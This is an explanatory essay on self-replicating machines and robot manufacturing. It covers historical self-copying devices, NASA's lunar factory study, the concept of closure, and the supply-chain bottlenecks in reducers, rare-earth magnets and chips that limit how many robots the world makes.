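The grid also removes the problem of precision. A cell is either in the right state or the wrong one, whereas a real shaft is always slightly too thick or too thin. If each generation of machine tools were 10% less accurate than the one before, errors would be almost seven times as large after twenty generations. A perfect copy of the description would not prevent this, because a machine cannot cut a shaft to 20 millimetres more accurately than it can measure 20 millimetres. People have found ways to avoid such decline, such as making three flat plates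 without starting from a flat one, by comparing them in pairs and scraping off the high spots. Self-reproducing robots would need methods like this, or measuring standards that do not drift.

Finally, the grid machine cannot repair itself, and a single wrong cell can ruin it. Von Neumann contrasted this with living things, which bypass most faults and keep working. He thought an organism that had to find and correct every error before continuing would not run for a millisecond.

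Von Neumann had described how a machine could assemble a copy of itself from parts, and Moore proposed machines that would also make the parts. They would take raw materials from air, water and soil and refine them with energy from sunlight. He expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part of the project, which he thought would take five to ten years and cost $50–70 million in the best case. The machines that people have built are far less ambitious.

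### Blocks, trains and cubes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, built some of the simplest self-copying objects out of wood in the late 1950s. His first set had two kinds of block, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. He put loose blocks in a narrow channel where they could not pass each other. When he shook the channel, the blocks collided but never linked. If the channel already contained a linked A-B pair, however, blocks that hit the pair tilted into the right position and formed more A-B pairs. Starting with a B-A pair produced only B-A pairs.

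Penrose's blocks contain no motor, computer or written description. Their shapes serve as instructions, and the shaking supplies the energy. They show how little copying can require when the surroundings are favourable, but they can pass on only the order of two blocks. Penrose later built more elaborate blocks that could copy longer chains.

Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to show how a machine could copy itself. His "organism" was a pair of cars on a siding, one that stored instructions and one that could sense passing cars and operate the points. When suitable single cars came round the main track, the pair diverted them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The first pair did not have to copy its instructions, because every instruction car already contained them. Jacobson worked out how a pair could copy the instructions, but did not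 build that version. He wrote that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts".

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the best-known machine of this kind, a Cornell University robot made of identical cubes. Each cube is about the size of an adult's fist and contains a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. A diagonal cut divides each cube into halves that can swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes can bend over, pick up another cube and put it down elsewhere.

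A robot made of four stacked cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The unfinished copy helped build itself. Scientists placed new cubes at feeding stations, and plates in the floor supplied power. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) says the robots cannot replicate unless experimenters keep supplying modules. Taller stacks are possible in principle, but Hod Lipson, who led the research, mentioned practical difficulties in building them.

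RepRap is a family of 3D printers with freely available designs. Unlike the Cornell robots, which assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts, a RepRap printer makes many of the plastic parts for another printer. People supply the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the new machine together.

Researchers at MIT have worked on robots that crawl over a lattice of standard blocks and extend it by adding more. The robots are also made of modules, so they could in principle assemble other robots as well as structures. This would make them more useful than a stack of cubes that only makes other stacks, but like the cubes, they would depend on a supply of finished modules.

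### Robots that grow by taking in modules

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, describe a more flexible kind of module, the Truss Link. It is a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each link contains two motors that push its ends in and out, a small computer with Wi-Fi, and two batteries. The magnet at each end can turn freely, so links can join at many angles. The materials cost more than $200 per link.

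A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three links can form a triangle, which can also steer. Six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by crawling or toppling over. If the tetrahedron picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, it moves at least 66.5% faster down a slope. Wyder and colleagues showed every stage of this growth with real links.

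In a demonstration of a simple repair, a seven-link robot attached itself to a spare link and dropped its walking stick, which stood in for a link with a flat battery. It then toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked away with it. Links are programmed to let go when their power runs low, so in this case the robot doesn't have to identify which part has failed. It needs a slope to lift the new link and to let the old one roll away.

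In the experiment most relevant to self-reproduction, one robot helped to make another. The seven-link robot stood on a platform with a narrow slot, reached through the slot with its walking stick, and lifted a flat arrangement of six links from below. The loose ends of the arrangement then shuffled together to form a tetrahedron, which crawled off after about ten minutes. After the team's last change to the setup, this worked in three of ten attempts.

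This fell just short of self-reproduction because the parent had seven links and the offspring six, so the offspring would have had to pick up another link before it could do the same for a third robot. The team showed that step separately but did not report a full cycle from parent to grandchild. A person also controlled the links from a keyboard, partly through prewritten movements, and had to learn the job. The team kept adjusting the obstacle and the carpet during 37 attempts at folding a tetrahedron without another robot's help. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth attempt.

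| Machine | Parts supplied, and what each contains | Energy | Control | Copies shown | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Wooden blocks with hooks | Shaking | Shape of the blocks | More pairs while loose blocks last | Depends on the shaking |
| Jacobson's railway | Cars with stored instructions or sensors and switches | Railway's power supply | Circuits in the cars | A second pair of cars | Depends on passing cars |
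| Cornell cubes | Cubes with a motor, electromagnets and a processor | Plates in the floor | Processors in the cubes | A second stack of four | 2.5 minutes |
| Truss Links | Links with two motors, a computer, magnets and batteries | Batteries in the links | Person at a keyboard | Three six-link robots in ten attempts | About 10 minutes |

### How much the parts do

Von Neumann's warning about the choice of parts applies to all these machines except perhaps Penrose's. The stack of four cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes, but it only had to arrange four finished cubes. If people spent ten hours making each cube, including its motor and processor, the robot's work took about a thousandth of the total time needed to make the copy.

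Simulations by Wyder and colleagues give a measure of how much the parts contribute to assembly. In 2,000 simulated runs, six links received random commands for 20 minutes. The links formed the flat shape that can fold into a tetrahedron in 44.3% of the runs, though the starting positions made this more likely. Random commands often get this far because the magnets pull nearby links together. However, random commands never produced a tetrahedron, and the human operator also found that step hard.

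The surroundings help too. Penrose's channel keeps the blocks upright and in line, Jacobson's track brings each car to the right place, and the Truss Links rely on ledges, slopes and a slot of the right width. It is fair to object that people designed these surroundings to make copying easy, though robots in a car factory also depend on a place designed for them. Robots that had to do without people would have to build and maintain such surroundings as well.

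Copying itself from simpler parts would be a more meaningful achievement for a robot, but much harder. Suppose a robot places each part correctly 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes. It will join four finished cubes without an error 96% of the time. If each cube arrived as 100 components, the robot would have to place 400 parts and would succeed less than 2% of the time. It would then need the inspection and error correction that factories use, and somebody would still have to supply the motors and chips. If the robot received copper wire and sheet steel instead, it would have to make the motors as well.

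FANUC's robot-building plants are further along this scale than the laboratory machines because they assemble useful robots from many ordinary components. But they rely on suppliers for those components, as the cubes rely on the feeding stations, so closure is low in both cases.

The supply of finished modules also limits how far a population can grow. With 1,000 Truss Links, robots could assemble 142 seven-link robots, with six links left over. They could then rearrange themselves and take links from broken robots or from each other, but the population could not grow further without a machine that can make links.

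## How much of itself a factory could make

To make their own modules, robots would have to build and maintain workshops, refineries and mines. In the milestones Freitas and Gilbreath list, a system first duplicates itself from finished parts and subassemblies, later from feedstock such as sheet metal, and finally from raw materials alone. The Cornell cubes reached only the first of these milestones.

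### What closure measures

Freitas and Zachary divide closure, the share of a copy's needs that a system can supply itself, into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape everything in its copy, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control every step itself. A solar-powered factory that people steer from Earth could have complete matter and energy closure but not complete information closure. Even a factory with full closure takes in sunlight and ore, but nobody has to send them.

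A single percentage can mislead because it depends on whether engineers count mass or kinds of part. A 100 kg robot might contain 95 kg of frames, casings, screws and wire in 50 kinds of part, and 5 kg of chips, sensors, magnets and bearings in another 200 kinds. A workshop that makes only the first group has 95% closure by mass but 20% by kinds of part.

A factory that can make every kind of part may still make too few of them. A workshop that produces ten bearings a week cannot keep up with robots that need a hundred. Freitas and Zachary therefore ask whether a system can make every kind of part it needs (qualitative closure), whether it can make enough of each (quantitative closure), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput closure).

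If a factory cannot make bearings, engineers can add a grinding machine, but the grinder may contain other parts that the factory cannot make. Freitas and Zachary point out that the additions end only if each new part requires, on average, fewer than one further new part. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 parts and each new part requires an average of 0.5 more. The factory must then add 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, for a total of 2,000 parts. With an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and with an average of 1 it is infinite. The world's industry makes all its own machines, with human labour, so the process can end. Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

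### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 NASA team tried to fit such an economy into 100 tons. Its seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots, modified from front loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc, and the chemical sections would use hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil. Mobile robots would install the finished machines and make repairs. A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor would supply 1.7 megawatts.

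After the first year, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components annually. It could use them to widen the disc or to build a new seed for another site. The team chose the one-year replication time and the mass in advance as trial values. The mass was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The team then checked whether a plausible set of machines would fit these numbers.

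Industry uses perhaps 300 fabrication techniques, according to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, but the team thought four would be enough. A robot would shape plaster moulds for casting aluminium, and a laser would cut, weld and smooth the castings. Aluminium vapour would settle into thin sheets for mirrors, solar cells and wire, and an extruder would draw molten basalt into insulating fibre.

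If a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, 100 tons of machinery contain about a million parts, in perhaps a thousand kinds. The casting robot would prepare moulds for 100 parts at a time, so it would need 10,000 batches a year. That leaves 52 minutes per batch, or about 30 seconds per part. This pace seems achievable for simple shapes, especially as the robot would keep patterns for common parts. But plaster castings are accurate only to about a tenth of a millimetre, so a bearing seat would need the laser.

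Freitas and Zachary mention closures of 90–96%, with the rest imported as "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those percentages come from earlier studies of non-reproducing space factories. According to Freitas and Merkle, the 1980 team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. Their design included a chip plant, so in principle the factory would need no regular imports.

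The team did not prove that its factory could make all its own parts. According to the appendix, a proof would require listing every screw, spring and washer and showing that the factory could make each in the right quantity within a year. Even for a simple system, that would probably take tens of thousands of hours. The team argued instead that lunar machines would contain the same general classes of part as machines on Earth, such as bolts, shafts, pulleys and pipes, and that the factory's processes could make every class. This argument is reasonable for bolts but weaker for parts that need unusual precision or purity.

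The estimates for information have held up better. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card today. The plans would therefore be easy to store, but it is hard to write plans that machines can follow without human corrections.

### The price of the last few percent

Even a factory that can process every material may have to dig up an enormous amount of soil to find the rarest ones. Freitas and Zachary calculate this for each element *n* with the ratio

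R*ₙ* = O*ₙ* / (E*ₙ* I*ₙ*).

Here O*ₙ* is the element's share of the factory's mass, I*ₙ* is its share of the soil, and E*ₙ* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 2% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, the factory needs 0.02 / (0.93 × 0.001), or about 21.5 kg of soil, for each kilogram of the copy it builds. The plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much the robots must dig.

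To copy itself, a 100-ton factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need about 298,000 tons of lunar soil, or 2,984 kg per kilogram of factory. The NASA design used only 18 elements and would need 4,500 tons, or 45 kg per kilogram. Either could make more than 90% of itself from no more than 14 kg of soil per kilogram, so most of the soil would be dug to supply the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

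### What imports do to growth

Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory has 96% closure by mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. If every factory makes one copy per round, after ten rounds there are 2^10 = 1,024 factories, 1,023 of them new. Building the new ones takes 4,092 tonnes of imports, whereas shipping them whole would take 102,300 tonnes. In general, *n* doublings of a seed with mass M and closure *c* require (2^*n* − 1)(1 − *c*)M of imports.

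This is a large saving, but half of the imports go into the last doubling. If suppliers can send only 4 tonnes a year, they can support one new factory a year, whether ten factories already exist or a thousand, so growth is linear instead of exponential. With 99% closure the same shipments would support four new factories a year, and only full closure would remove the limit. A stockpile doesn't help much, because doubling it allows just one more doubling of the factories.

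The essential part that runs out first limits how many factories can be built. If each factory needs 500 imported processors and 100 imported lenses, a stock of 10,000 processors and 600 lenses is enough for six factories. The other 7,000 processors are useless until somebody finds more lenses or a substitute.

Existing factories would also decline. If 32 factories each contain 4 tonnes of imported parts that last ten years, they need 12.8 tonnes of imports a year just to replace worn-out parts. A system with 99.9% closure can still fail completely, although it may take longer.

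### Starting with cruder machines

One way to raise closure is to start with a factory that cannot copy itself and use it to build up the missing industries. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models this approach for the Moon in a spreadsheet. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control with a delay of about 2.5 seconds.

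The first set of machines makes a second set out of poor alloys. Weak metal has to be thicker, so the model assumes that the second generation is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, and the third 1.5 times as heavy. By the fourth, the metals are good enough that the machines need no extra weight.

Heavier machines take longer to copy. At 0.5 kg an hour each, the eight printers produce about 24.5 tonnes a year if they have power 70% of the time. They could print a 7.7-tonne set of machines in less than four months, but a set 2.5 times as heavy would take more than nine. Commercial printers at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At 0.1 kg an hour, the heavier set would take almost four years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in them, which should be much faster.

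In the model, 12 tonnes of launched equipment grow over about 20 years into an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes launched, the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. These totals assume increasing closure, with lunar factories making 90% of their electronics in the third generation and 100% in the sixth. The spreadsheet balances mass, energy and production time, but it has no design for the machines that would make the electronics. It therefore shows how valuable full closure would be, but gives much less evidence about whether a small industry could achieve it.

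Simpler parts are useful on Earth too. The NASA appendix advises designers never to specify more accuracy than a part needs, because simpler machines can make parts with looser tolerances. For example, a robot could use plain metal sleeves instead of ball bearings, though this would increase friction and wear.

However, simplification can go too far. In the earlier example of robots that maintain themselves, upkeep used 30% of their labour. If cruder parts raised the time to build a robot from 2,000 hours to 5,000, upkeep would use 60%. If the robots also wore out twice as fast, upkeep would use 110%, and they could no longer maintain their numbers even though they made more of their own parts.

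### A probe that copies most of its mass

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft of about 70 kg that lands on asteroids and is designed to copy only part of itself, roughly 70% of its mass. A robotic arm collects metal powder, and the probe mixes it with an organic binder to make a clay. A 5 kg printer shapes the clay into parts, heat burns off the binder and fuses the metal, and the arm assembles the parts.

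The first probe carries the remaining parts for all its descendants: chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and the wiring inside motors. Copying stops when these run out. People on Earth would handle some of the navigation, so information closure is also incomplete.

A closure of 70% can save very little launch mass. The probe can make 47 kg of itself, but nearly all of that is equipment for mining and copying. It cannot make the other 23 kg, which contains most of what a probe needs for exploring. An ordinary probe without the copying equipment would weigh about 25 kg, so each copy saves only about 2 kg. Borgue and Hein estimate that launch costs would break even after about 17 copies, though the masses they list suggest about 23.

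Borgue and Hein considered printing the electronics and solar cells too. The printers for these weigh more than 100 kg and are difficult to copy, so adding one would let the factory make those parts but would also add many others it couldn't make. They also say they left out much of the detail of the copying process to concentrate on the technologies it would need.

| Proposal | Type of evidence | Closure | Main imports |
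|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | Paper design | Goal of 100% for materials, parts and energy | None planned |
| Metzger and colleagues | Spreadsheet model | Electronics reach 100% in the sixth generation | Robots and electronics at first, then chips |
| Borgue and Hein | Paper concept | 70% by mass | Chips, solar cells, optics and wiring |

Physical tests have covered only pieces of such systems. In 2008 and 2010, Metzger's team and its collaborators tested chemical plants designed for the Moon on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, but by then NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production. Nobody has connected mining, refining, fabrication and assembly into a system that copies itself.

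Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on 3D-printed electric motors, a sensible place to start because excavators, pumps, machine tools and robots all need them. He argues in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that a factory needs close to 100% closure of matter, energy and information, and that it must be able to make both each part and the tools for making it. A printed motor therefore counts fully toward closure only if the factory can also make the printer, the magnetic material and the wire.

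### Why chips are usually the last import

Chips weigh little and are extremely hard to make, so any sensible plan imports them for as long as possible. In the first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues describe for a lunar industry, the listed electronics come to about 390 kg, or 5% of the mass. Making them on the Moon would require heavy machinery, which the industry would also have to copy. But if the industry keeps doubling, launching enough chips from Earth becomes too expensive within a few decades.

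The NASA team allowed 7 tons and 20 kilowatts for its chip plant, which was 7% of the seed's mass and little more than 1% of its power. The estimate came from a personal communication in 1980, when chips had far coarser circuits than they do now. One of today's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, weighs far more than that whole plant. Lithography machines also contain chips, so Metzger and colleagues would use chips from Earth in the first lithography machines made on the Moon.

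They expect the Moon's early chips to have fewer transistors in the same area, but to be good enough. It is very plausible that such chips could control machine tools. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand where an IBM 360/30, a computer from the 1960s, directed six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran each shift. Matching the output would have taken about 30 hand-operated machines and 30 operators.

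Replacing those last four people is harder with coarse chips, because a robot that can see and handle objects needs much more computing power. Lightbot 0's computing module draws up to 25 watts. If coarse chips needed 1,000 times as much energy for the same calculations, the module would draw up to 25 kilowatts, and at that rate 68 robots would use all 1.7 megawatts of the lunar seed's power. Designers could reduce the demand by using wheeled robots, which don't have to balance and can wait several seconds for each decision.

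Ellery has proposed going back further, to vacuum tubes, which switched signals in the first electronic computers. A factory can make them from metal and glass or ceramic, without the extremely pure silicon that chips require. Vacuum tubes could run a pump or a simple motor controller. But if each tube weighed 10 grams, replacing a billion-transistor processor would take 10,000 tonnes of tubes, the mass of a hundred lunar seeds.

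Older electronics would therefore probably be enough for pumps, machine tools and simple robots, but not for the large AI models that might direct them. An AI whose factories could make only coarse chips would have to switch to much smaller models or rely on modern chips that people had already made. Freitas and Merkle define closure as a replicator's ability to access all the resources it needs, so salvaged chips count for as long as they last. If each robot needs 100 grams of chips that work for ten years, ten million robots need 100 tonnes a year. A large stockpile could keep a fixed number of robots running for decades if the chips did not deteriorate in storage, but a population that kept doubling would soon use it up.

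## The factories, parts and people that robots need today

A humanoid robot on sale in 2026 makes none of its own parts, including its chips. People assemble it from components that many companies supply, and those companies depend on mines, refineries, power stations and ports. Robots that carried on without people would have to run this whole supply chain themselves, and they could get stuck at any step that only a few plants or skilled workers can do.

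### From a finished humanoid back to the mine

At the end of the production line, workers bolt the limbs to the torso, connect the wiring, load the software and calibrate the joints. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, the parts for one robot cost between about $30,000 and $150,000. Actuators account for 40–60% of that, sensors and cameras for 10–20%, computers and controllers for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each.

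Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. A typical actuator contains a motor, a reducer, bearings, an encoder and a circuit board that controls the current. Electric car makers already buy similar motors and circuit boards in huge numbers, so robot companies can draw on that supply, but precision reducers are harder to get.

For robot wrists, engineers use a compact type called the strain-wave reducer. A thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval cam that presses the cup against the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth, so the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, apart from friction, with a hundred times its torque. The cup bends twice in every turn of the motor,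 or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, and a small flaw in the steel or the teeth can ruin it. Few companies make these reducers well. McKinsey names Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and the newer Chinese maker Leaderdrive, and says a new production line needs special tools, precise measuring equipment and long tests before customers will trust it.

Some humanoids also have screws in their limbs that turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. McKinsey considers planetary roller screws, which can carry heavy loads, an even tighter bottleneck than strain-wave reducers. MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that three companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A handful of firms, such as ATI and OnRobot, make the sensors that measure force and twist in every direction. They automate little of the production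 because each sensor needs careful calibration.

The frame and the windings are easier to buy, but making them depends on the power grid. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so 20 kg of frame takes about 300 kilowatt-hours, enough to charge a humanoid's battery more than a hundred times. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the molten metal can freeze in the smelter, and restarting the smelter may take months. Ships, trains and lorries connect all these places, and they also need fuel, ports and repairs.

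Most humanoids also use computers from the same supplier, the American company NVIDIA. Five of the best-known Chinese makers, UBTECH, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot, were among the first customers for its latest Jetson module, according to MERICS. If the modules stopped coming, rival makers would all stop production.

### What happened when magnets ran short

The most powerful electric motors use permanent magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, describes how companies make them. Miners extract the ore, and mills crush it and concentrate the useful minerals. Chemical plants then separate the rare earth elements, which is difficult because the elements are chemically similar. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metals, the metals into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. In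 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets.

In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths and of magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply within weeks, and some carmakers in other countries cut production or temporarily closed plants. Tesla needed the same magnets for its Optimus robot. Fortune reported that Tesla might have to wait six months or more for an export licence, and Elon Musk said production would move only "as fast as the slowest and least lucky component in the entire thing". China eventually granted licences and exports recovered.

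This episode is useful evidence because little besides the magnet supply changed. The car plants still had their workers, machines, power and designs, yet some of them stopped. It was also a mild test, since the magnet factories kept running and a government could end the shortage by signing papers. The IEA's account suggests that replacing the magnet factories, had they failed, would have taken years, because few companies outside China make the necessary equipment and buyers can wait several years for it. The IEA notes a similar weakness for the battery, since only a handful of companies supply key equipment for processing graphite.

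A robot industry could do without some of these materials. After China cut rare earth exports in 2010, Japan reduced its demand for them by 30%. Motors can also work with weaker magnets or none, but they then weigh more for the same force. The extra weight hardly matters for a machine bolted to the floor, but it does for a humanoid, which has to lift its own motors with every step.

### How many robots the world makes

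In a study published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
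| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ. MERICS gives 12,800 for China, or about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,200 worldwide. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 for China, or roughly 80% of the total, which implies about 18,000. The counts may differ partly because some sources count robots made and others count robots shipped.

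Output has kept growing quickly since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Counterpoint's figure of more than 16,000 for the third quarter, about as many as in all of 2025. That brings Counterpoint's nine-month total to more than 38,000. If the year's total is just above 50,000, as Counterpoint forecast in August, output will have doubled about every seven months.

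Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into the humanoid trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Counterpoint's figures for early 2026 support them. Of 22,000 humanoids, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% (about 2,900) to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but that share presumably includes robots rented out for entertainment, such as dancing at shopping centres. Even if the output of robots for uses like these doubles every few months, that doesn't show that a robot can do a mechanic's job.

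### The parts that would run out first

To find the limits on growth, Denain and Rivière asked how many humanoids the world could build each year if every existing factory sold all its components to robot makers. For most parts, the number is very high. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a tenth of a percent of its battery factories' output could supply a million humanoids with 2 kilowatt-hours each.

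Reducers limit production the most. The study's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. The supply of strain-wave reducers, about 12 million a year, would be enough for a million. Humanoid output in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to an annual rate of 64,000. If all of those robots matched the study's parts list, they would need about 13% of the world's planetary reducers, though many of the robots now on sale are small and probably need less.

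McKinsey ranks the bottlenecks differently. It is most concerned about roller screws and strain-wave reducers, and thinks suppliers could expand production of cycloidal reducers more easily. Denain and Rivière count what factories make now, whereas McKinsey assesses how hard it would be to make more. McKinsey's question seems more important for robots that had to maintain their own supply chain.

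The estimate of 500,000 also assumes a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. If each of the 50 actuators in a pair of hands like those of Optimus needed its own small strain-wave reducer, in addition to the 12 in the rest of the body, the present 12 million reducers would be enough for only about 194,000 robots. Robots may need hands like these to repair other robots, so a shortage of reducers could limit the most useful humanoids more than simpler ones.

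None of these limits is permanent. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chip plants. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a ten- to thirtyfold increase is plausible if demand suddenly jumps. Chinese manufacturers have already taken business from established Japanese rivals. They accept lower margins, and because their suppliers and customers are often nearby, they can test and improve designs faster.

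### How fast people could build more factories

The study's main scenario begins at the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. It assumes that funding is unlimited and that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers carry out the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, although they expect such robots to speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

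Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and the study puts the likely minimum for a new factory in China at six to nine months. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though companies there could convert a car factory in six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space robots need by using RoboFab, the plant where Agility Robotics makes its humanoid Digit. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and makes perhaps 150–500 robots a year, but the company aims for 10,000. If it reaches 60% of that, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The study estimates that about 40,000 workers would be needed to build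 the factories and 40,000–120,000 to run them.

The number of workers the twenty factories would need is the weakest of these estimates. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number per square foot, the factories would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot, but the evidence leaves a very wide range for the number of workers. None of these figures include the people who make the reducers, magnets, steel and chips.

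Denain and Rivière also looked at wars, which have forced industries to expand suddenly. American production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War raised that to 2.8, an acceleration of about 2.2 times. For Soviet tanks the acceleration was about 1.4 times. They use these two values as their range, but some of their cases fall outside it. Production of small first-person-view drones accelerated by only about 1.2 times after the invasion of Ukraine, while growth in American synthetic rubber production rose from almost nothing to a factor of 4.65 a year. An acceleration within the range would shorten the doubling time for four-legged robots from ten months to between five and eight.

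According to the study, making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck, especially with reducers. The wartime comparisons may be too pessimistic, since robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, or too optimistic, since a wartime government can order a car company to make something else. These production estimates are for what people could do with the support of the whole economy, and robots working on their own would first have to learn those people's jobs.

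### From quartz to a data centre

The chips in a robot and in the data centre that trains it start as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99% pure. Chips need far purer silicon, so a chemical plant converts this silicon into a liquid that boils easily, distils it and turns it back into a solid with less than about one foreign atom in a hundred million. Another plant melts the purified silicon and slowly pulls a single large crystal out of the melt. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, thin discs that are usually 30 centimetres across. The crucible that holds the melt is also made of quartz, and much of the quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

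In the chip plant, machines cover the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating, and etch away the film where the pattern leaves it exposed. The plant repeats this process, called lithography, for each layer. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. For the finest patterns, the plant uses machines that project extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it relies on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors.

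After the wafer is tested, saws cut it into chips. A packaging plant then mounts each AI processor next to stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Technicians install the processors in a data centre, which needs transformers, cooling and a steady supply of electricity. Several companies design their own AI chips, but as Cotra points out, they still depend on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. She says AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity.

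Many older plants can make the simpler chips that control a robot's motors. But the IEA reports that companies making semiconductors from alternatives to silicon, such as gallium nitride, and companies refining very pure gallium rely on only one or two suppliers of specialised equipment.

### What people still do in a chip plant

Machines have moved and processed wafers in modern chip plants for years. Carriers on overhead rails move boxes of wafers between machines, and a robot arm inside each machine loads them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* describes newer robots that are not limited to these fixed routes. In older plants with low ceilings, wheeled robots can carry the boxes. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot reads gauges, checks temperatures and listens for air leaks. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC has tested mobile robots for inspection rounds.

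These robots mostly find problems, and people fix them. A manager at Boston Dynamics says that inspection robots give maintenance teams "more wrench time". Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip plants, has put a robot into one customer's plant to help with complex maintenance, but robots of this kind work alongside technicians and rely on their direction. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's plant in Austin, said that jobs such as fitting a rubber sealing ring into a machine and driving in a screw are still hard for robots.

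Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises a study by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. As of April 2026, people still did much of the routine inspection, part replacement and calibration of chip-making machines by hand. According to the study, more than 97% of the transport and packaging of spare parts is unsuitable for robots, and the industry takes more than eight years on average to get from recognising the need for a standard to using it in plants.

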